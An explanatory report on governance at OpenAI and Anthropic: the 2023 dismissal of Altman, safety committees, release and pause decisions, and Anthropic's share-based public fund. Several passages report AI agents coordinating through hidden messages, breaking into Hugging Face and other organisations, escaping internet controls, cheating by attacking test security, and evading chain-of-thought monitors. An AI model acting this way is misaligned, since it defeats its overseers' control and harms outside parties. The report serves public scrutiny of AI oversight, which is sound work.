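Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the investigation that Altman had accepted. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). Both men had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so their independence was open to question, though Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt it.

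WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal, and the board's announcement accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The board was not acting on worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast development was moving, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
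- The directors expected to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise it.
- They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI treated the last finding, that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal, as support for him, and the new board expressed full confidence in him. But very little that a chief executive does requires a board to dismiss him. Boards usually have to decide whether dismissal is wise, and on that question WilmerHale found only that the decision was the directors' to make. The first finding confirms that the directors gave their real reasons, but not that Altman had misled them.

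Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). OpenAI published the summary but not the full report, so outsiders cannot tell which of Toner's examples the lawyers examined or whether they thought the examples were true.

Altman regained his board seat when the review ended. OpenAI also added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, who both still serve, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It also created more board committees, including one on the mission.

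Some of these changes address problems the old directors had described. A hotline gives frightened employees a way to report a chief executive, and a stricter conflict policy might have revealed the Startup Fund sooner. None of the changes would help a board uphold a decision while its staff walked out. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The two-thirds requirement in the October 2025 bylaws also made it harder to dismiss the chief executive.

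### What witnesses added under oath

Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has shown that two of the company's senior executives supplied much of the case against Altman. For nearly two years after the dismissal, the public had understood it mainly as a clash between outside directors and management.

Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, and sent it to all three in a form designed to disappear. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

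Sutskever also admitted that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. He conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

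Murati supplied some of that firsthand knowledge in a recorded deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she testified Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. This appears to be the episode described in the memo, so the accusation no longer depends on Sutskever's second-hand account.

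That testimony seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not drive the decision. They could both be true if the directors had no particular fear of GPT-4 Turbo but had stopped believing what Altman told them, including about safety checks. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her complaint about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

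Murati's conduct that week is harder to explain. She had given Sutskever the evidence, but she was the first to sign the letter demanding that the directors resign. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about his possible return, in which she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Toner testified that Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, even though her own support would have done that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own choice would decide it.

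Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had a reason to go easy on it. This makes his criticism of Altman more credible than it would be from an enemy. His criticism of the old board deserves a little more caution because it helps OpenAI's case, although WilmerHale had already reached much the same view of the board.

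### A weak power, or a strong one badly used?

Many people concluded that an independent board cannot control an AI company once its staff and investors can go elsewhere. Altman made a similar point in a podcast interview that came up at his trial. He said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure. Entrepreneur en Español's *El drama de la salida de Sam Altman de OpenAI* concludes that formal control of a company is not necessarily real control, and advises boards to establish ways to use their authority before a crisis.

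This reading explains why three directors who still held a majority gave way to people who had no vote on the board. It also explains why Microsoft had so much influence without a board seat, and why Sutskever, who had for a year wanted Altman removed, signed the employees' letter three days after the board announced the dismissal.

It does not explain why the staff were so united. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, although he had worked with them for years. Most of them had seen no evidence against Altman when they signed their letter, which attacked the process the board had followed. The directors still had some power. They kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for almost four months and obtained an investigation.

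On the other reading, the directors had the power they needed but used it incompetently. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main responsibilities, and that dismissal is appropriate if the chief executive is not advancing the mission. Almost everything WilmerHale and the witnesses described fits this reading. The directors did not check the memo, gave no examples in their announcement, and failed to secure the support of their interim chief executive. Within two days they needed a second one, who also wanted to see evidence.

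But a better-run dismissal might also have failed. Thrive's offer would still have been at risk, and Microsoft would still have wanted to keep Altman away from its competitors. Murati's texts are the strongest evidence that a fuller explanation might not have been enough. She knew more about the case against Altman than almost anyone at OpenAI, and told him on Monday morning that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", but she kept working for his return.

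The second reading explains more of what happened, while the first identifies a problem that good preparation could reduce but not remove. The employees' ability to leave determined how much the dismissal would harm the company, and the directors' mistakes left them with hardly any allies when that harm became clear. A board that tried again would want its evidence checked, its reasons ready to publish, a successor committed to staying and its largest investor at least neutral. Arranging this would mean confiding in more people, any of whom might warn the chief executive.

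## Who decides whether a model is trained further or released

OpenAI's directors had no part in the decision to launch ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic now have written procedures for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, and executives at both companies make the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can then halt the release. Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release, so only the company's board could overrule its executives.

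Many decisions to stop or continue never reach a board. Engineers may have less than an hour to decide whether to shut down an AI agent that seems to be breaking into another computer system.

### A joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, which was supposed to review major models before release. Microsoft bypassed it in 2022. Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) gives the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India, apparently with an unreleased version of GPT-4, without the joint board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Microsoft first denied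 using GPT-4 in the test, then conceded that some results came from an early version that the board had not reviewed.

According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of the independent directors in a hallway after a board meeting. Altman had not brought it up. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that when Helen Toner asked for proof, she found approval for only one.

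A right of approval is worth little if the people who need the approval can go ahead without asking.

### From test results to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's release procedure is in its Preparedness Framework, which covers the risk of severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research itself. A model can reach a High or a Critical level in each. Under the April 2025 version, a decision goes through four steps:

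1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do. If it reaches the High level, they also report on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model. He can reject the panel's recommendation.
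4. The SSC can ask for information and review the decision. It can require more safeguards or halt the release.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews at every stage from research to release, with the Safety Advisory Group available to review the conclusions and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) overseeing them. The SSC is the first body in this sequence that does not work for the chief executive.

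These steps can happen quickly. In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and on the evening of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

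Much of the test evidence is public. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

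Researchers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed these findings against Astra's better overall behaviour and released the model with extra monitoring.

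OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, the most dangerous part of the release, with a programme for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, who briefed reporters about the model's abilities. OpenAI's posts about the release do not name anyone who approved it or mention the SSC.

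The decision is also hard to reconcile with the framework that was supposed to govern it. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for such models to the framework before any model reached that level, but it still had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical. It decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient "under our Preparedness Framework", although the framework did not yet specify what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. An independent committee would be most useful in this situation, because the executives were setting the standard while applying it.

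### The Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent committee of its board, with Zico Kolter as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. Company leaders were to brief it on safety tests for major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. Sam Altman, who had served on the committee, left it that year.

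The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware preserved the committee's powers. The committee may require safeguards or a halt even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds, so it can disagree with the Preparedness Framework as well as with how executives apply it.

Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026. If the four earlier members all still serve, the committee has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. To halt a release by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano, who do not sit on that board, would need one of the other three to vote with them. That is easier than winning a majority of the full Foundation board, where they would need four more votes.

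Until 2026, outsiders knew nothing about how the committee used its power. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it ever had. Six months later, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that on "many other" occasions, its requests for information before a final review had also delayed a model.

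These informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. Until it finishes its review, the committee can hold up a launch by asking for another test, without anyone having to vote against the chief executive. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models, the concerns or the length of the delays. He said nobody had pushed back, which could mean that executives respect the committee or that it asked only for things they were willing to give.

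The SSC's authority over training is less clear. The committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards, which could include a pause in training. But the agreements mention only halting releases, and a model can do serious damage before it is released.

### Decisions to keep a model running

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running them in supposedly isolated computing environments as agents, which can take a series of actions on their own. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

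OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. Not For Private Gain recounts that the agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May, and that a team noticed this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack came days later. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly and to law enforcement.

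The decisions on 27 June and 7 July in effect kept a dangerous model running, and the people documented as making them were staff. Nobody has established publicly whether the SSC knew about the earlier warnings. If it did not, its right to halt a release did not help, because nobody was proposing a release.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run ten days later under stricter security requirements.

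The same announcement introduced a rule for stopping agents quickly. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In November, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the company's *Safety* news page.

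A part-time committee cannot meet within 30 minutes of every alert, but it could approve the rule in advance, check afterwards whether staff followed it, and decide when a paused run may restart. OpenAI's announcement gives the SSC none of these roles, although the company has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had to pause again in September because its earlier precautions had evidently not been enough. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use that involved its most capable models working with tools.

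Three days after the press reported that pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, dated 28 September, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A day later, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) described the model as scrapped. OpenAI's November account confirms that the company held the model back but does not identify who made the decision.

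### From test results to release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff wrote a report on each model that needed a full assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, then decided whether the model had crossed a danger threshold and whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust.

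The trustees would therefore have seen the evidence before a release, which is more than the Trust's 2023 terms clearly guarantee, but they could only advise, not vote.

The two people who signed, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders and members of Founder LLC. Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The two may well disagree about a model, but neither is an independent check on the founders.

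Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, and what protections are in place. In each report, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's governance commitments as similar to those in earlier versions, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably still make the decision, with the board and trustees informed.

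Outside review is one addition. Anthropic commits to having at least one expert, disinterested outsider review the Risk Report once its models are "highly capable". It defines this mainly by what they do to AI research, and either of two conditions is enough:

- The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means no more than about five times the cost of the people.
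- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would have to see roughly that much in one year. This is a high bar, and Anthropic decides whether its models have reached it. Executives who wanted to avoid outside review could dispute what the normal rate would have been.

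Anthropic also recommends that every leading developer with such models restrict what insiders can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". Someone other than the CEO has to enforce that restriction on the CEO, and at Anthropic only the board can.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of this Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause if it could not put the right protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge.

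Anthropic argued that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, and it promises more only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

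This is a reasonable argument about what is best for the world, although Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. But the change makes the company harder to oversee. Under the old policy, a director or trustee could ask whether the required safeguards were ready and insist on a pause if they were not. Now they must ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and executives who want to release a model can nearly always make a case that they do. The company's plans for better safeguards are also public goals rather than firm commitments.

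Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. Individual directors' votes and the trustees' advice are not disclosed.

The directors elected by the Trust might have voted for all of that year's policy changes, but they could not have stopped most of them without someone else's support. They became a majority of the board only in April, about two months after the rewrite, and lost that majority on 22 May, when Jay Kreps stepped down. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the third of these revisions took effect four days after he left. Of the five versions issued that year, at most two (those of 2 and 29 April) took effect while the Trust's directors had a majority.

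Anthropic has since signalled that it will not slow development alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

Anthropic has nevertheless paused some work when something went wrong. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests because the test environments were wrongly set up. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The revised policy no longer commits Anthropic to such pauses, though it allows them, so each one depends on the judgement of executives and directors at the time.

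### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's account of the October prospectus. Neither member is a founder, and the Trust elected Narasimhan and probably Liddell.

The company has not disclosed whether the committee can stop a release. Under Delaware law, a board committee has the powers that the board gives it, which can range from reading reports to deciding in the board's place. If the board gave this committee the right to withhold approval of a release, two people chosen by the Trust could hold back a model even while the Trust lacked a majority on the full board. If the committee can only advise, its members need votes from other directors to stop a release. In late 2026 there were probably six directors, only three of them chosen by the Trust.

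The committee has only two members, so it could also deadlock easily. If Narasimhan wanted to delay a model and Liddell did not, the outcome would depend on whether a release needed the committee's approval or could go ahead unless the committee objected.

Judging by what each company has made public, the SSC is stronger than Anthropic's committee. It has a stated right to halt a release, two state governments are on record as having required it, and it has caused delays, according to testimony. Neither member of Anthropic's committee works for the company, but the same is true of the SSC, which also has two members with long experience in AI safety research.

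### Who is on record as deciding in 2026

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 and what is known about who made them. An "independent appointee" is a Trust-elected director or a trustee at Anthropic, or a member of the SSC at OpenAI.

| Date | Decision | On record as deciding | Independent appointee documented as taking part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Board approval required after consulting the Trust; votes not disclosed | Implied by the rules; individual roles not disclosed |
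| 27 June and 7 July | OpenAI lets cybersecurity evaluations continue, then resumes them after a crash | OpenAI staff; names not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halts external cybersecurity evaluations and pauses riskier training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
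| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with limits on cybersecurity use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The delays Kolter described, formal and informal, are missing because he did not date them. They happened before he testified in May 2026, but may have been in an earlier year. They are still the only documented cases at either company of independent appointees delaying a model.

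Independent appointees may have made a difference that the last column doesn't show. Suppose the SSC would refuse any model above a certain level of risk, and Altman knows roughly where that level is. He would fix or shelve risky models before they reached the committee, so it would never have to refuse one. The public record would look the same as that of a committee that approved everything, even though the SSC was making the company much safer.

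The pauses don't show that the committee works either. OpenAI had other strong reasons to stop after its models attacked another company, with the police informed and the press asking questions. Anthropic also paused after its incidents, although its trustees have no veto and its board committee has no publicly documented one. A handful of decisions at two companies prove little, but they suggest that the incidents influenced the pauses more than the way each company appoints its overseers did.

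Restarts and releases are a better test of independent oversight than pauses. After an embarrassing security failure, an executive may want to pause anyway, but usually has a commercial reason to restart as soon as possible. Knowing whether the SSC had to approve the restart on 28 August and the release of Astra six days later would tell readers more about its influence than all the pauses in the table. If the SSC reviewed both and asked for changes, OpenAI could say so publicly without revealing any secrets about the models.

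### Not For Private Gain's assessment in September

Not For Private Gain asked for much of this information in its September 2026 review of OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware. It rated OpenAI "compliant" on the SSC's power to require safeguards and halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony. It rated OpenAI only "presumed compliant" on the committee's contractual right to approve safety decisions, because OpenAI has not published the contract. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources.

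The group worried most that a committee of part-time directors could not keep up with that summer's incidents. It asked OpenAI to disclose when the company told the SSC about each incident, how much money and staff the committee has, and whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could disclose this in the annual public report on its mission that the agreements require. The first report was due around late October.

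Not For Private Gain also objected to a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, applying largely to models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. It does not give the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Under it, OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for input, whereas the Preparedness Framework provides for working with them on tests.

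The difference matters because California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks. Not For Private Gain takes the weaker document as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the stronger one. A less damning explanation is that any company's lawyers would put as little as possible into a document it can be fined for violating. Even so, most of the steps that bring a release decision to independent people are now ones OpenAI could skip without a fine under that law.

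OpenAI had already accepted part of the criticism. In August, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The company also strengthened the SSC by adding Christiano, and its November post says the committee oversees safety reviews. These steps address some of the group's concerns, but they do not show what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack or whether it approved Astra. Not For Private Gain mentions a separate accusation that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI has contested that accusation.

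### Where the committee gets its evidence

A committee that depends on executives for its information can end up like OpenAI's board in 2022. The SSC could also get information from the company's safety researchers and outside evaluators, but both had difficulties in the autumn of 2026.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on matters the SSC has to judge. Wang co-led the programme that builds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. The three addressed a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because they considered these bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

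In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked an article about less monitorable models or worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urge OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it agreed that its models should remain monitorable, according to reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which relays a CNBC report.

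The public accounts do not show who is right about the dismissals. But whatever the reason for them, if the researchers are right that their colleagues are frightened, staff are less likely to take concerns directly to the SSC. Those who noticed the agents' messages in May could have warned the committee this way.

Outside evaluators could make up for some of this. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can examine models during training, but the published terms don't let them delay a release.

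Their access is narrower than an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but gave them terms that fall short of Altman's promise.

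Apollo's assignment comes closest to what the SSC would need for a release decision. Its team of six will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot confirm it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it can publish. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

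## Funds that hold AI company shares for the public, and who runs them

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tied large blocks of shares to public purposes. If either company delays a model, its share price may fall, which would also reduce the money meant for the public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

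The managers of such a fund choose which charities, researchers or displaced workers it pays. If the fund's shares carry votes, the managers may also help elect the company's directors. Even managers who own no shares themselves have more to give away when the share price rises, so they have a reason to dislike decisions that would lower it.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

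The first 5% is about 847 million Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Associated Press, 2026), which implies about 18 billion shares in total. The fund's shares would be 4.7% of that total, so Anthropic probably calculated the 5% before adding the new shares it sold in November.

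The value of this stake can change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on their second, which reduced the value of the stake's 847 million shares by about $7 billion. That loss was 35 times the $200 million Anthropic had already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers.

Accounts differ on whether the fund has its shares yet. In late October, the Associated Press's *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* reported that stockholders would still have to approve the fund once the listing was complete. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the fund has received the shares. But WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, also published after the listing, still calls the 5% a plan. Treating the 5%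 as a plan is safer, because a company can set shares aside before its stockholders vote.

If the approval goes to the general vote after the listing, the founders can grant it with their 50.1%, even if every public shareholder objects to giving away a twentieth of the company.

### What it means for Anthropic to own the fund

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. A US charity would find it harder to give money directly to a large group of people, many of whom might not be poor.

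This flexibility comes with weaker outside control. A nonprofit foundation has to give away at least a set fraction of its assets every year, and its tax returns are public, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. For a private foundation the fraction is generally about 5%, which on $70 billion would be $3.5 billion a year. An LLC doesn't have to pay out anything. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told the newspaper that with an LLC "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

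The lack of a minimum matters because Anthropic in effect owns part of itself as long as the fund keeps its shares. Other shareholders bear the cost, and the public gains, only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

The fund's managers cannot help elect Anthropic's directors, because the fund's Class N shares carry no vote in those elections. Delaware law also generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary it controls. But Class N shares usually become Class A when an unaffiliated holder acquires them, so a charity that received shares instead of cash could probably vote them, though the founders would keep their 50.1%.

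### Who chooses the managers

When Anthropic announced the fund, it did not disclose who would oversee it or who would receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the company promised more detail on the fund's governance in the following months. Under Delaware's default rules, an LLC's owner controls it, so Anthropic can appoint and dismiss the managers unless the fund's operating agreement, its internal rulebook, gives that power to someone else.

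Anthropic acts through its board, so under the default rules the directors elected by the Trust and the founders would choose who runs the fund. If every seat were filled, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three. If one of the Trust's seats were empty, a three-to-three split would leave the existing managers in place, unless the chief executive still had a casting vote and used it to remove them.

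Fund managers may avoid spending that embarrasses Anthropic if the company can dismiss them. Suppose a large customer replaces 10,000 call-centre workers with Claude. Paying those workers would fit the fund's stated interest in the labour market, but it would also draw attention to the fact that Claude had replaced them. A manager who depended on Anthropic might choose a less awkward cause, and outsiders would struggle to show that the choice was wrong. Brian Mittendorf, accounting chair at Ohio State University, has warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess, EconoTimes reports.

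Critics accuse AI companies of using donations to win goodwill from a worried public, according to Associated Press. Daniela Amodei told AP in May that being a public benefit corporation helps investors, employees and outsiders understand Anthropic's intentions and "hold us accountable to them". Outsiders can hold Anthropic accountable more easily if it states the fund's goals before spending the money. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, expects the real test to come if that benefit becomes costly.

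Anthropic could let the Trust appoint the fund's managers. The trustees' experience in global health and economics would suit the work, arguably better than it suits overseeing AI safety. But they would be responsible for a fund that shrinks whenever Anthropic's share price falls, and the point of the Trust is that its trustees have no financial reason to care about that price. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, also runs a global health charity of the kind the fund might support, so he would have to stay out of some decisions.

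### How large the fund becomes if Anthropic triples in value

Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The company did not disclose the baseline in October. UA.News reports that it is the $83 offering price, which puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share.

Suppose the price triples to $249. The fund's share then depends on how Anthropic counts the later steps.

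If the steps compound, each threshold is 50% above the last, so the thresholds are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. At $249 the company has passed two of them, so the fund may hold 5% + 2 × 2% = 9%.

If each step is half of the original baseline, the thresholds are $41.50 apart, at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and $249. The company has reached four of them, so the fund may hold 5% + 4 × 2% = 13%.

| Share price | Multiple of $83 | Fund's maximum share if steps compound | Fund's maximum share if each step is half the baseline |
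| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| $249 | 3 | 9% | 13% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

Anthropic's wording fits the 13% reading better. The company promised shares "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline", which suggests that it measures every increase from the same starting point. UA.News also describes the later steps as rises from the offering price. Both readings produce the $124.50 threshold, so it does not help to decide between them.

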